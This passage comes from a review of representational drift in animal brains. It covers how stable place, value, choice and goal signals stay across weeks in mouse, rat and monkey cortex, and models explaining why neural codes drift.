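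They also cite neurons that can keep their selectivity for months in the face patches of monkeys, regions of visual cortex that respond strongly to faces. They connect this stability with long-term knowledge, which seems to have relatively stable representations in the cortex. A monkey sees faces throughout its life, whereas a laboratory mouse may have known its maze for only a few weeks. The face neurons could therefore be stable because the knowledge is old rather than because of the area they are in.

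A stable area can also receive input from a drifting one. Van der Veldt and colleagues note that the lateral septum, which lies downstream of the hippocampus, has a comparatively stable code. Such an area still needs a readout, either fixed or adaptive, that keeps its code stable as its input changes. Researchers who find a stable area know where to record, but they still have to explain how the brain keeps that area stable.

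The main weakness of this comparison is that the studies used different animals, tasks and recording methods. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, a preprint from June 2026, avoids this by measuring four regions in the same six mice at the same time. Peters and colleagues identified more than 110,000 neurons in the upper layers of the retrosplenial, visual, somatosensory and motor cortex over 47 days.

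They found no sign that motor cortex was a stable exception. Similarity fell with a time constant of 9.1 sessions in visual cortex, 9.3 in retrosplenial cortex, 9.5 in motor cortex and 9.9 in somatosensory cortex, or 32 to 35 days. The correlation between neighboring sessions did differ by region, but it was lowest in motor cortex, at 0.40, and highest in retrosplenial cortex, at 0.50. If some areas were generally much more stable than others, this experiment should have had a good chance of showing it.

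The preprint is weaker evidence about the neurons that control movement. Peters and colleagues measured how activity varied with the mouse's location, which is not what motor cortex mainly controls. They also imaged the upper layers, whereas the recordings from rat motor cortex came from layer 5, which is deeper. They used one-photon imaging, the method Katlowitz and colleagues criticized in the songbird study. Labeling only some of the neurons should have reduced blending, but any error that grew over time across the whole image would make all four regions appear to drift at a similar rate. The preprint is good evidence against a simple ranking of cortical areas, but it does not overturn the findings in rats.

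### Different signals in the same area

Stability can also depend on the signal. Franco and Goard (2024), in *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex*, imaged 4,701 neurons in six mice over five consecutive days. The retrosplenial cortex helps an animal relate its surroundings to the choices it makes there. The mice entered one of two virtual mazes with different wall patterns and used a joystick to turn left in one and right in the other. They were correct on about 74% of trials, leaving enough errors to separate neural activity related to the maze from activity related to the turn.

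Franco and Goard trained classifiers on the first day's activity and tested them on later days. Signals for the context (which maze the mouse was in) and the outcome (whether it got water) were more stable than signals for its choice of turn, both in single neurons and in the population. The result was less clear when they simply correlated each cell's responses across days. Responses related to outcome were the most stable, but those related to context did not decline detectably more slowly than those related to choice.

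The recordings lasted less than a week, and the analysis included only neurons that responded reliably across days. This selection probably makes the area as a whole look more stable than it is, but it is less likely to explain the differences between signals, since it applied to all of them.

This ordering fits poorly with the view that stable signals carry the behavior, because the choice of turn, the signal closest to what the mouse does, was the least stable of the three. Another area may command the turn, with retrosplenial cortex supplying a reliable signal for context. Franco and Goard suggest that flexible coding of choice could help a mouse adapt when the correct response changes. In either case, a decoder that reads context from retrosplenial cortex might keep working after one that reads choice had started to fail.

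### Stability by chance

If a researcher follows enough neurons, some will look stable even if none belongs to a core. Suppose each of N neurons has the same probability, q, of keeping its tuning through any given week. The number expected to keep it for k weeks in a row is

N · qᵏ

If each of 1,000 neurons has a 0.8 probability of keeping its tuning from one week to the next, about 328 will still have their original tuning after five weeks. Those neurons would look convincingly like a distinct stable group, even though they have kept their tuning so far only by chance.

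After five weeks, a population with a true core of 328 stable neurons, in which all the others had changed, would look the same as one in which 328 neurons had kept their tuning by chance. After ten weeks, all 328 core neurons would still have their old tuning, but only about 107 of those that had kept it by chance would. Researchers should therefore select the apparently stable cells from early sessions and test them on later ones. Stable cells in any area, including the stable ensemble reported in prefrontal cortex, need to pass this test.

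Some neurons can appear stable by chance. *Emergence of Task-Related Motor Cortical Dysfunction in Mice with Progressive Parkinsonism* (2026) sorted neurons in the motor cortex by whether they fired more or less during movement. In healthy mice, 4% of the cells that fired more and 10% of those that fired less stayed in their category at three or more ages between 14 and 20 weeks. The paper suggests that these cells might be an ensemble important for the movements. But if a fifth of all neurons fell into a category at random each time, 4% of those in it at one age would also be in it at the next two (0.2 × 0.2). A separate statistic that corrects for chance agreement was 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is evidence of weak stability across the population, but it doesn't identify a special group.

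Evidence for a stable core also depends on the null model, the pattern expected if there is no core. *The respective activation and silencing of striatal direct and indirect pathway neurons* (2023) describes two controls for recordings from mouse striatum. The researchers compared each neuron's activity across sessions up to about 30 days apart, then repeated the comparison after pairing cells at random or swapping a cell for its nearest neighbor. Activity was more similar when the neuron was matched with itself than in either control. This rules out complete turnover and checks that the software matched the cells correctly. It does not establish a stable core, because slow drift that affected every neuron equally would produce the same result.

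Some neurons probably drift less than others for a reason. In the experiment by Climer and colleagues, for instance, more excitable place cells were more stable. But a difference in average drift rate does not establish that there is a permanently stable core, since the slower cells may also change eventually. The steady decline toward zero in the figure-eight maze would be expected if few or no cells were permanently stable, while the fitted floor of 0.6 in the rats would be consistent with either a stable core or a mostly stable population. Checking individual cells in the maze data would be difficult, because the software could follow only about 100/N percent of them across N sessions, or around 7% across all 14.

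A stable core also has to contain the information that the task requires. In parietal cortex, the 2% of active neurons that were informative about the trial type every day would be about four cells in a view of 200. The whole area contains far more neurons than the microscope could image, so 2% of them might still be enough for a readout. But the brain would have to find those cells and give little weight to the many others that were just as informative on any given day. In their decoder analysis, Rule and colleagues found that the recorded cells alone were not enough for a perfect fixed readout.

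### Whether the stable cells drive the behavior

A neuron's activity can be stable and informative about a behavior without contributing to it. The 2022 rat study also examined the "wet-dog shake," an innate movement in which a rat rapidly shakes its whole body. Some neurons in motor cortex and the striatum fired in time with the shakes, and this relation remained stable for weeks. But circuits further downstream generate the movement, and rats can perform it without either area. The stable activity probably reflected signals about the movement from elsewhere in the brain or body.

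*Motor cortex is required for learning but not for executing a motor skill* (Kawai et al., 2015) concluded that rats no longer need motor cortex once they have learned a skill like the lever task. The activity of the stable motor cortex neurons in that task may therefore have reflected the movement without producing it. The case for stable neurons in the striatum is stronger, because other work has shown that the striatum helps control the learned movements.

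To show that a stable core of neurons carries the function, researchers would have to silence it and, separately, an equal number of drifting neurons, then compare the effects. The two groups should be equally active and equally informative on the day they are silenced, because otherwise a difference could reflect signal strength rather than stability. If the view is right, the animal should perform much worse without the stable neurons than without the drifting ones.

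The closest test so far concerns the stable inhibition in HVC. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted a large fraction of the inhibitory neurons there. The birds' songs were severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days, which supports the idea that inhibition matters. But the experiment did not compare stable cells with drifting ones, and muting so many neurons would probably disturb the whole circuit.

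The birds eventually recovered a song very similar to the original, even though the neurons remained muted and some activity in HVC was still abnormal. Such severe damage is very different from ordinary drift, but the recovery shows that even cells the behavior depends on at one time may not be essential later. A decoder that relied on the muted neurons would have permanently lost its signal even though the song returned.

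## How stable goal, rule and value signals are

The previous sections mostly covered signals for places, images and movements. Signals for an animal's goal might drift less. A mouse's route and surroundings vary a little every day, but a drop of milk stays attractive as long as the mouse is thirsty, so the neural code for that goal may need less revision.

Researchers have looked for goal, rule and value signals mainly in two regions at the front of the brain. The activity of some neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eye sockets, varies with how much an animal values the available options. In the medial prefrontal cortex, where the two halves of the brain face each other, the activity of some neurons varies with the animal's place in a task and the choice it is about to make.

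The experiments measure value (how much an animal prefers one option to another), choice (the option it takes) and rules (which link a cue to the action that earns a reward). These are all narrower than a goal in the everyday sense.

### Forty weeks of choosing between juices

Zhang and colleagues (2024) reported the longest recordings in *The representation of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex is longitudinally stable*. They used a two-photon microscope to image orbitofrontal neurons while mice chose between juices, and followed individual cells for up to 40 weeks.

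*The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex* (Livi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the task in detail. A mouse with its head held still smells two odors at once, one from each side. Each odor stands for a juice, and a stronger odor means more drops. The mouse then licks the left or right spout to get the juice offered on that side.

The choices reveal how much the mouse values one juice relative to the other. If q_A and q_B are the quantities on offer, the researchers fit the curve

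P(choose B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−X)), where X = a₀ + a₁ log(q_B / q_A)

The mouse is indifferent when X is 0, which means q_B / q_A equals e^(−a₀/a₁). If this ratio is 2, one drop of juice A is worth two drops of juice B to that mouse, so three drops of A have a value of 6 in units of B. Livi and colleagues recalculated the ratio for every session, so a neuron can count as encoding the value of juice A on two days even if the mouse has come to like A less in between.

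Zhang and colleagues found neurons that encoded the value of a single option, others that encoded which option the mouse chose, and others that encoded the value of the chosen option. To measure drift, they compared each cell's activity in every pair of sessions using cosine similarity. This treats the cell's activity in each session as a list of numbers, a and b, and calculates

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

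where |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. They also checked whether the cell encoded the same variable in both sessions. By both measures they found a high degree of stability, with modest drift.

Cosine similarity ignores changes in the overall strength of a response. If a neuron fires at 2, 4 and 6 for one, two and three drops of juice in the first week, and at 1, 2 and 3 many weeks later, the similarity between its responses is 1. But a decoder fitted to that neuron in the first week would now decode three drops as one and a half. This is a bigger problem for value than for a choice between left and right, because value varies by degree. The result is strong evidence that cells keep their roles, but weaker evidence that an old decoder would still give the right amount.

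When Livi and colleagues reanalyzed recordings from this line of research and allowed each neuron to encode several variables, about half encoded two or more. A cell that mainly encodes the value of juice A and weakly encodes the chosen side could lose the weaker signal but keep its main role. A test of whether the cell still encodes "the same variable" could miss that change.

The mice seem to need the lateral orbital cortex for the juice task. According to *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, an earlier paper on the same kind of task, silencing this area changed the relative values of the juices and made choices more variable. However, Miller, Botvinick and colleagues (2022) conclude from work with rats that orbitofrontal value signals drive learning rather than choice.

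### Extrapolating to a lifetime

Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the drift they measured would not randomize the circuit within a mouse's lifetime. In a fully randomized circuit, a cell's late activity would be no more similar to its own early activity than to another cell's.

To make such an estimate, researchers measure how fast similarity falls as the interval between sessions grows, then calculate when it would reach the level for unrelated cells. In an invented example, similarity is 0.8 between neighboring sessions and 0.7 between sessions 40 weeks apart, while unrelated cells score 0.3. At that rate, similarity would take 200 weeks to fall from 0.8 to 0.3. That is nearly four years, longer than the two or three years that laboratory mice usually live.

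The baseline of 0.3 matters because cosine similarity can be high even for cells with opposite tuning. If one neuron fires at 1, 2, 3 and 4 as the value of an offer rises, and another at 4, 3, 2 and 1, their similarity is 0.67. A researcher who assumed that unrelated cells score 0 would greatly overestimate how long the circuit stays stable.

Such an extrapolation assumes that drift does not speed up (for example, as the animal ages), that the cells the researchers could follow are typical of those they lost, and that the mouse keeps doing much the same task. It also describes an average, so some cells could change completely while the circuit as a whole stayed far from random. But 40 weeks is already about a third of a mouse's life, so Zhang and colleagues have to extrapolate less than researchers who recorded for two or three weeks.

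A decoder could also become unreliable long before the code is random, so "not randomized" is a low standard. The conclusion also depends on the animal's lifespan. The code in the invented circuit above would not become random within a mouse's lifetime, but at the same rate of drift it would do so within a few years in a monkey or a person.

### A decoder that lasted 24 days

*A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules* (Muysers, Chen and colleagues, 2024) directly tested how well a decoder trained on earlier recordings worked on later ones. Eight mice ran in an M-shaped maze. In the central arm, a mouse smelled either vanilla or coconut, and the odor indicated whether a food pellet would be at the end of the left or the right arm. Once the mice had learned the task, the researchers imaged neurons in the deep layers of the medial prefrontal cortex on 13 days over a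 24-day period, using a head-mounted microscope and a thin lens implanted in the brain.

A decoder fitted to activity in the central arm on day 1 still accurately predicted which side arm the mouse would choose on day 24, with no detectable decline over time. About 15 randomly selected neurons were enough for roughly 80% accuracy across the whole period. The decoder also worked on activity from before the left and right paths began to separate, so its predictions did not depend on the mouse having started to turn.

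The tuning of individual neurons to position was less stable. For each neuron, the researchers plotted activity along the left and right routes separately and correlated each curve with the one from day 1. The correlation fell by about 0.006 per day, to about 0.5 on day 24. Counting back at that rate gives a starting value of about 0.64, so most of the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 was present at the start and probably reflects noise or short-lived fluctuation.

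If the decline were exponential, these figures would give a time constant of about 90 days, much longer than the 33 days in the figure-eight maze and closer to the 71 days in the rat striatum. But the comparison overstates the stability of the prefrontal cortex, because Muysers and colleagues included only neurons that were active on every recording day, about 48% of the total.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why those neurons were active on all 13 days. The software found about 83% of one day's neurons again on the next. If every neuron had the same 0.83 probability of reappearing each day, only about 11% would have been active on all 13 days (0.83¹²), far fewer than the actual 48%. Some neurons must have been more persistent than others, or at least easier to see. Muysers and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron may disappear from the recording because it has fallen silent or moved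 out of focus.

Leaving out the other half of the cells probably makes the area look more stable than it is, and a downstream neuron might receive input from both halves. But the researchers selected cells for being active, not for keeping their tuning, so this selection can't fully explain why cells that preferred left trials on day 1 still tended to prefer them on day 24.

It is less clear that the stable signal represents a goal. Muysers and colleagues fitted a model that predicted each neuron's activity from the mouse's position, its speed and the location of its goal. Position influenced about 68% of the cells, speed about 42% and goal location about 26%. Together, the three variables explained only 13% of the variation in activity. Their contributions stayed the same over the weeks, so the goal signal showed no sign of fading, but most of what lasted was a map of the routes through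 the maze.

"Goal location" here also means only the place where a mouse was going to eat. Both arms offered the same food, so the neurons' activity could not show what the mouse wanted.

### Reversing the rule

Each odor was paired with one arm, so a decoder that appeared to predict the mouse's choice could have been detecting the odor, vanilla or coconut, instead. To test this, Muysers and colleagues swapped which arm each odor signaled in six of the mice. After these mice had learned the new rule, the decoder trained under the original rule still predicted which arm they chose. A decoder that relied on the odor would usually have predicted the wrong arm.

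The researchers then restored the original rule, and the mice relearned it. By then, up to 68 days had passed since the last recording under that rule. Position tuning had drifted further, but the old decoder still predicted the choice well above chance.

This stability is impressive, but the decoder's predictions follow the mouse's route under either rule. A researcher could use the decoder to predict where the mouse will go, but not to find out whether the mouse thinks vanilla means left or right. That would require a signal that changes when the rule changes.

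The map was also stable under other changes. A decoder worked about as well after a week without the task as after a week of daily sessions. When the researchers put mice in a maze of the same shape with new stripes and dots on the walls, decoders trained in the familiar maze predicted choices equally well and position slightly less well.

But stability depended on training. In a separate group of mice that were still guessing (47% correct), tuning changed more over four days than in trained mice, and decoders located the mouse less accurately. Muysers and colleagues attribute the trained mice's greater stability to learning the task, but note that longer experience of the maze might be enough to explain it. Either way, a decoder fitted early in training would probably become outdated sooner than one fitted afterward.

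Choice signals are less stable than this in some brain areas. In the retrosplenial cortex, Franco and Goard found them less stable than signals for context or outcome. In the parietal cortex, the set of cells that distinguished left from right trials changed quickly.

### What a cue is worth

In the maze, a signal for the goal was hard to separate from a signal for the route. Ottenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *A stable, distributed code for cue value in mouse cortex during reward learning*, avoided this problem by keeping the mice in one place. The mice smelled odors that were followed by a reward always, half of the time or never. They learned to lick in anticipation, and licked more for odors that were more likely to be followed by a reward.

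Licking created a similar problem, because a neuron involved in licking would also be more active after a promising odor. The researchers therefore fitted a model that predicted activity from odors, licks and rewards together, then removed one predictor at a time to see how much worse its predictions became. Among 5,332 neurons recorded with electrodes in five mice, 24% encoded the odor cues, 11% encoded licks and 16% encoded both.

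A neuron that responds to an odor does not necessarily encode its value. To test for value, the researchers used two sets of three odors, with the same three reward probabilities in each set. A neuron that encodes value should respond most to the two odors that always precede a reward, about half as much to the two that sometimes do, and least to the other two. The researchers compared this pattern with 152 alternatives, which included every rearrangement of the three values across the six odors and models in which a neuron responded only to certain odors. The value pattern was the best fit for 14% of the neurons that encoded cues, a larger share than for any other pattern that distinguished between the odors. A decoder fitted to the activity of these neurons could estimate the value of an odor that had been left out of the fitting.

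To test stability, Ottenheimer and colleagues imaged part of the medial prefrontal cortex in other mice over three sessions with the first set of odors. Neurons that encoded cues or licks kept doing so. A model fitted to the third session predicted activity in the first two better than chance, though less well than in the third. Some of these mice learned the second set of odors on separate days, and models fitted to one set predicted activity about equally well for both.

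Because the result generalized to new odors, it is better evidence for a value signal than a stable response to one smell would be. But the team could follow only 20 to 65 neurons per mouse across just three sessions, and a better-than-chance result is possible even with considerable drift. The value signal for an odor could also change. In 15% of the value neurons recorded with electrodes, a model in which responses followed the odor's recent reward history fitted better than one with a fixed value per odor.

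A neural signal for value can also persist after the value changes. A 2019 study followed orbitofrontal neurons in mice that had learned to expect a reward after a cue. The same neurons kept responding to the cue even after the rewards stopped. This makes sense as a long-term memory, since the cue might predict reward again. But because the signal is stable, a decoder trained to detect "this cue means reward" could be misleading, giving the same output before and after the mouse stopped expecting one.

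Where a neuron sends its output may also affect how stably it carries such information. *Projection-specific Routing of Odor Information in the Olfactory Cortex* compares neurons in a smell-processing area over three sessions of a task in which mice respond to some odors and ignore others. The signal for an odor's good or bad meaning was more stable in neurons that project to the medial prefrontal cortex than in those that project back to the olfactory bulb. One group had only 41 neurons and the other 46, so this is only weak evidence that the prefrontal cortex receives a relatively stable version of the signal.

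### The same neurons, different juices

A signal that is stable over time may still change its meaning when the options change. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys that chose between two juices in one block of trials and two different juices in the next. Symbols on a screen showed the offers, and the monkeys chose by moving their eyes.

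Most cells kept the same role. A cell that encoded the value of a single juice in the first block usually encoded the value of a single, different juice in the second. For example, one cell's activity varied with the amount of kiwi punch on offer in one block and with the amount of apple juice on offer in the next.

Xie and Padoa-Schioppa compared 504 task-related cells with 255 from control sessions in which the juices stayed the same. Cells kept their roles about as consistently in both groups, so changing the juices did not detectably disturb the circuit's organization. The comparison tested two alternatives that had seemed plausible. The cells for kiwi punch might have fallen silent until kiwi punch returned, while other cells took over for apple juice, or all the cells might have changed roles at random.

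Cells that worked together in the first block continued to do so with the new pair of juices. Those that had encoded the value of the preferred juice usually switched to encoding the value of the new preferred juice, and likewise for the less preferred juice.

In a further experiment, one juice, A, appeared in both blocks but changed rank. The monkey preferred A to B in the first block, but in the second it preferred a new juice, C, to A. The cells for A typically switched to C, and the cells for B switched to A. If neurons were tied to the taste of a juice, the cells for A should have stayed with A.

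Suppose a researcher fits a decoder to the first block so that neuron 1 gives the value of A and neuron 2 gives the value of B. In the second block, the monkey is offered three drops of A and one drop of C. Neuron 1 now responds to C and neuron 2 to A. The decoder therefore estimates a small amount of A and a large amount of B, although B is not on offer. The researcher can't detect the mistake from the decoder's output alone, because it looks normal.

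A decoder for "the better option" would do well in both blocks, because the cells' activity tracks rank. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa caution that the activity may instead depend on the range of quantities in which each juice was offered, since they always offered the preferred juice over a smaller range.

The switch isn't drift, since it happened within a session and the task had changed, but it limits what drift experiments can establish. The mice in the juice task chose between a preferred juice and a less preferred one. If mouse neurons switch in the same way, a neuron could keep the same role for 40 weeks because the juices on offer stayed the same, then encode something else as soon as a new juice appeared. A decoder's age would then be a poor predictor of whether it still works.

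### When the goal changes

An animal can also change its goal while its actions and surroundings stay the same. In *Orbitofrontal Cortex Signals Expected Outcomes with Predictive Codes*, Riceberg and Shapiro (2017) recorded from orbitofrontal neurons in rats that had to go to one of two places for a reward, and occasionally switched which place had the reward. Part of the rats' behavior was identical whichever place they were heading for, so the researchers could compare neural activity during the same action with different goals.

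When more than 20 rewarded trials came between switches of the rewarded goal, the population vectors for the two goals became stable and opposite, so the neurons most active for one goal were the least active for the other. These patterns predicted which goal the rat would choose on a given trial. With fewer than 10 rewarded trials between switches, activity still changed quickly after each switch, but it did not settle into opposite patterns or predict how accurately the rats chose.

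A decoder fitted during a long run of consistent rewards could therefore fail when rewards became less predictable, even on the same day. The rats still had to choose a place on every trial during the unpredictable periods, so the lack of a clear goal signal in the decoder's output would not show that they had no goal.

A change in what an animal wants can also change which information is easy to find in its neural activity. In *Orbitofrontal cortex spontaneously recovers latent information about outcomes upon devaluation*, rats learned that different odors called for different responses and led to rewards with different flavors. Flavor didn't affect the correct response, and as the rats learned, orbitofrontal activity came to represent mainly what the task required. Information about flavor remained latent and returned when the rats ate their fill of one reward. A decoder fitted before this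 change would have learned its weights from activity that carried only a weak flavor signal.

It is not yet known how general these effects are. In a 2026 conference abstract, *Behavioral perturbations of tuning dynamics in rat orbitofrontal cortex*, Knoll and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether orbitofrontal neurons keep the same code across days and tasks.

There is good evidence that value and choice signals stay stable in tasks that animals have learned well and keep performing under similar conditions, especially the juice task and the M-shaped maze. This evidence doesn't extend to an animal's goals in general. To justify trusting a goal decoder months later, researchers would need to test the same decoder weights as the animal moved between several goals, with different rewards and different reasons to want them, and then repeat those tests after a long gap.

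## Why neural codes drift

Retesting a goal decoder after a long gap shows whether it still works, but not how much longer it will. That depends on what makes the code change. If synapses change at random, nothing limits the drift except whatever corrects it. If learning slowly moves the code toward a preferred state, drift should slow as the code gets closer. If new memories disturb old ones, how long the decoder keeps working depends on what the animal does next.

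These forecasts can diverge widely. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* reports that neurons' preferred orientations drifted by a median of about 0.3 degrees per day, or roughly 6 degrees over 20 days. If each neuron's preference takes random steps, its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of time, because steps in opposite directions partly cancel. That distance would be about 12 degrees after 80 days. It would be 24 degrees if each preference kept moving in one direction, and might never get much beyond 6 if something pulled each preference back toward its starting point.

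### Random change and the learning that counters it

Synapses change even when the neurons they connect are silent. In *Statistical learning and representational drift*, Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025) attribute this to random molecular events, such as proteins being replaced and receptors moving. They propose that the brain counters these changes by continually relearning the regularities of its surroundings, even when those surroundings stay the same.

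The visual cortex researchers tested how visual experience affects drift. For 28 days, seven mice wore goggles that let them see contours of only one orientation. Neurons that preferred the missing orientations did not drift the most, which suggests that neurons don't need exposure to their preferred orientation to keep it. The overall amount of drift hardly changed, but most preferences moved toward the orientation the mice could still see. Shuffling the directions of these changes among the 414 neurons eliminated the population's overall shift, while shuffling the sizes had little effect. Three weeks after the mice got their normal vision back, the original spread of preferences had largely returned.

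The researchers modeled the change in each synapse as

Δw = ρ(w) (kH + ξ)

Here H is the Hebbian change, the product of the activity on the two sides of the synapse, and k sets its strength. The random change is ξ, and ρ(w) makes strong synapses change more than weak ones. With normal vision, Hebbian learning strengthens the inputs that already drive each neuron, which counters the random change. With the goggles, it favors inputs tuned close to the one visible orientation. Removing H from the model increased drift under normal vision and prevented the shift under the goggles. The model fitted the mouse data best when the random change was larger than the Hebbian change.

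Because H depends on a neuron's current activity and not on its original preference, this kind of learning can slow drift without reversing it. An old decoder would last longer than under purely random change, but would still fail eventually.

The model also doesn't fully match the evidence. Its preferences had only partly recovered almost three years after the simulated goggles came off, compared with three weeks in the mice, so something else must help restore them. The model predicts more drift without visual experience, but another team found that preferred orientations changed less during about eight days of darkness than during a similar period of normal vision. The goggle researchers suspect that the order of the sessions caused this, since responses tend to weaken over the first few viewings, but they don't rule out a mechanism that their model lacks.

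Recordings from the auditory cortex of mice support the same combination of processes. *Representational drift reflects ongoing balancing of stochastic changes by Hebbian learning* (Eppler, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examines two kinds of correlation between pairs of neurons. A signal correlation is high if two neurons respond, on average, to the same sounds. A noise correlation is high if their responses fluctuate together when the same sound is repeated, which may mean that they are connected or share inputs. In a seminar of the same title, Eppler reported that signal correlations predicted later noise correlations. Hebbian learning should produce this pattern, because neurons that respond to the same sounds are often active together. Simple network models reproduced it only when they included both Hebbian and random changes. The evidence is indirect, since the team inferred connections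 from activity, but it comes from a different sense and kind of analysis than the goggle experiment.

*A stable sensory map emerges from a dynamic equilibrium of neurons* (Chambers, Aschauer and colleagues, 2023) estimated how widely such turnover spreads through auditory cortex. Only a minority of neurons responded to the sounds at any one time, but the paper's model predicted that most would respond within 100 days. Even slow change can produce this result. If a silent neuron has a 1% chance of becoming responsive each day, 63% of silent neurons will do so within 100 days. The map of sound frequency across the whole population stayed stable, but a decoder fitted on the first day would give little or no weight to most of the neurons that later carried the signal.

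### Wandering among equally good solutions

Some random change may persist because it does no harm to what the network has learned. Qin and colleagues (2023) modeled a network that learns to give similar outputs to similar inputs. In simplified form, learning reduces

mismatch = Σ (xᵢ · xⱼ − yᵢ · yⱼ)²

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the input patterns for two stimuli, yᵢ and yⱼ are the output patterns, and the sum runs over all pairs of stimuli. If noise in the synapses makes two outputs more alike than their inputs, the mismatch rises and learning corrects it. But if noise rotates all the outputs together, every product yᵢ · yⱼ stays the same, so there is no error to correct.

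*Representational drift as a result of implicit regularization* (Ratzon, Derdikman and Barak, 2024) describes the result as an undirected random walk among equally good solutions. The model can therefore explain why representational geometry often outlasts the tuning of single neurons. It also implies that a fixed decoder will eventually become useless, even if the geometry never changes. According to a Simons Foundation article (2023), nobody has confirmed the model in a living brain, but it could be tested by checking whether neurons whose synapses turn over faster also drift faster, as the model predicts.

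Real drift may not consist of many small steps, however. Micou and O'Leary (2026) found in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout* that drift in parietal and visual cortex did not fit a Gaussian random walk, in which extreme steps are very rare. They contrast this kind of walk with abrupt jumps that affect only a few cells at a time. If each of 100 neurons changes by 1 unit, the squared changes add up to 100. If only one neuron changes, but by 10 units, the total is also 100, yet 99 of the old weights are still correct. An adaptive readout could identify the unreliable neuron and ignore it. A fixed decoder couldn't, so it would fail suddenly if it relied heavily on that neuron and barely change if it didn't.

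### Slow movement toward sparser codes

Solutions that perform equally well can differ in other ways, such as how many neurons they use. Ratzon and colleagues trained a small artificial network to predict what an animal moving along a corridor would see next. Many of its units became tuned to position, much like place cells. The researchers used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and added random noise to each adjustment. The error fell quickly and stayed low, but they continued training for far longer. During that time, the units' tuning kept changing. Gradually, fewer units were active, and those that remained active carried more information about position.

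An example adapted from the paper shows how noise can push a network in a consistent direction. Suppose a network has two weights, x and y, and its error is (xy)². When y is 0, the error is zero for every value of x. If x is 3 and noise moves y to 0.1, the error rises with y at a rate of 2x²y = 1.8 and with x at a rate of 2xy² = 0.06. The next adjustment therefore moves y back toward 0 and reduces x by one-thirtieth as much. If noise had moved y to −0.1 instead, the adjustment would have increased y but still reduced x. Over many steps, the changes in y cancel out while the small reductions in x add up. The network ends up at a lower x, where the same noise causes less error.

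In the corridor network, silencing units has a similar benefit, because a small change to the weights of a silent unit usually leaves it silent and doesn't affect the output. The directed drift toward sparser activity slows as the network approaches its sparsest state, while the undirected random walk continues indefinitely. When Ratzon and colleagues ran the published code for the model by Qin and colleagues, the model also became sparser before reaching the steady random walk that the original paper focused on.

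They then looked for this movement in four sets of recordings from CA1, a region of the hippocampus, in mice and rats. The animals were new to their surroundings in three sets and had three to five days of experience in the fourth. Over periods of 200 minutes to 11 days, the number of active cells or the share of place cells fell, while the average cell carried more information about position. In another set, from mice with six to nine days of experience, both measures held steady.

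This is the pattern the model predicts, but the researchers chose the four datasets because they thought the animals had had little time to get used to the environment. Activity might also decline in this way as an animal loses interest in a new place. If the model is right, a decoder fitted in the first few days will lose some of its inputs as cells fall silent, while one fitted later will be affected only by the undirected drift. That would fit Muysers and colleagues' finding that tuning changed faster in mice that had not yet learned their maze. Ratzon and colleagues add that natural surroundings are never truly constant, so the directed phase might never end outside the laboratory.

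### New memories over old ones

Devalle, Zou and colleagues (2025) propose in *Representational drift as the consequence of ongoing memory storage* that most drift could also come from storing other memories. An animal stores new experiences in many of the same synapses as old ones, so each new memory partly overwrites older ones. In their model, storing a memory sometimes strengthens a synapse between two active neurons and sometimes weakens one between an active and an inactive neuron.

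In one simulation, 15% of neurons are active in any given memory, and each eligible synapse has a 2% chance of changing. Both neurons in a given pair are active in about 2% of memories, and only one is active in about 26%. Each new memory therefore changes at most about 0.55% of all synapses. Twenty memories could alter about 11% of synapses, and 160 memories about 59%.

The team fitted a more detailed model of CA1 to two weeks of recordings from five mice. Replacing a random share of each cell's inputs between sessions reproduced the observed decline in similarity, and storing random memories could account for that replacement. Overwriting is therefore a plausible cause, but nobody knows what the mice stored between sessions. Any other process that replaced inputs at the same rate would fit equally well. The model also predicted that cells with high firing rates would be more likely to stay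 active, because they have many excitatory inputs and can lose some without falling silent. This was true in the recordings, but Climer and colleagues found something similar for excitable cells, which suggests there may be other reasons.

Experiments on repetition are a better test, because overwriting and purely random change predict different results. According to the visual cortex paper, Schoonover and colleagues (2021) found that smelling an odor every day halved the drift in the piriform cortex's responses to it. Devalle and colleagues simulated this by storing 20 unrelated memories between sessions and repeating a familiar odor in either every session or every eighth session. When the odor is repeated every session, at most 11% of the synapses change before the network restores its response to it, compared with up to 59% when it is repeated every eighth session. In the real experiment,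 both groups of mice also smelled an unfamiliar odor equally often, and responses to it drifted at the same rate in both groups, as the model predicts.

In the hippocampus, by contrast, repetition increases drift. Khatib and colleagues (2023) recorded from eight mice on a track for 200 minutes in a single day and found that the longer the mice were active there, the more their hippocampal maps changed. Geva and colleagues (2023) followed eight mice for ten days and found that the cells' overall firing rates drifted with elapsed time, while their tuning to position drifted with time spent on the track.

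Devalle and colleagues reconcile these results by considering how stable each area's inputs are. Suppose the input for a familiar place keeps 90% of its active neurons from one visit to the next. Its overlap with the original input is then 0.9² = 0.81 after two visits but only 0.9¹⁶ = 0.19 after 16. Each visit trains CA1 on the latest version of the input, so frequent visits move its code further from the original. If the input never changed, each visit would restore the original code. They point out that CA1 receives input from CA3, where place cells also drift, whereas the piriform cortex receives input from the olfactory bulb, where responses are extremely stable.

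The claim about the bulb is too strong, at least for awake mice, because a decoder lost much of its accuracy there in the four-week recordings described earlier. The bulb may still be stable enough for the explanation to work, but to show this, the researchers would need to compare both pairs of areas in the same animals. The visual cortex researchers suggest instead that the contrast arises because Hebbian learning is faster in the hippocampus, so each new experience changes more there.

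The most direct test of the overwriting account went against it. Elyasaf, Rubin and Ziv (2024), in *Novel off-context experience constrains hippocampal representational drift*, recorded from mice that visited a familiar track repeatedly over several weeks. After each visit, they put the mice in a new environment for an hour. Place cells drifted less, although the overwriting account predicts that the new memories would overwrite more of the old one and speed up drift. Elyasaf and colleagues suggest that different memories occupy different regions of the space of possible activity patterns, so each memory limits how far the others can drift.

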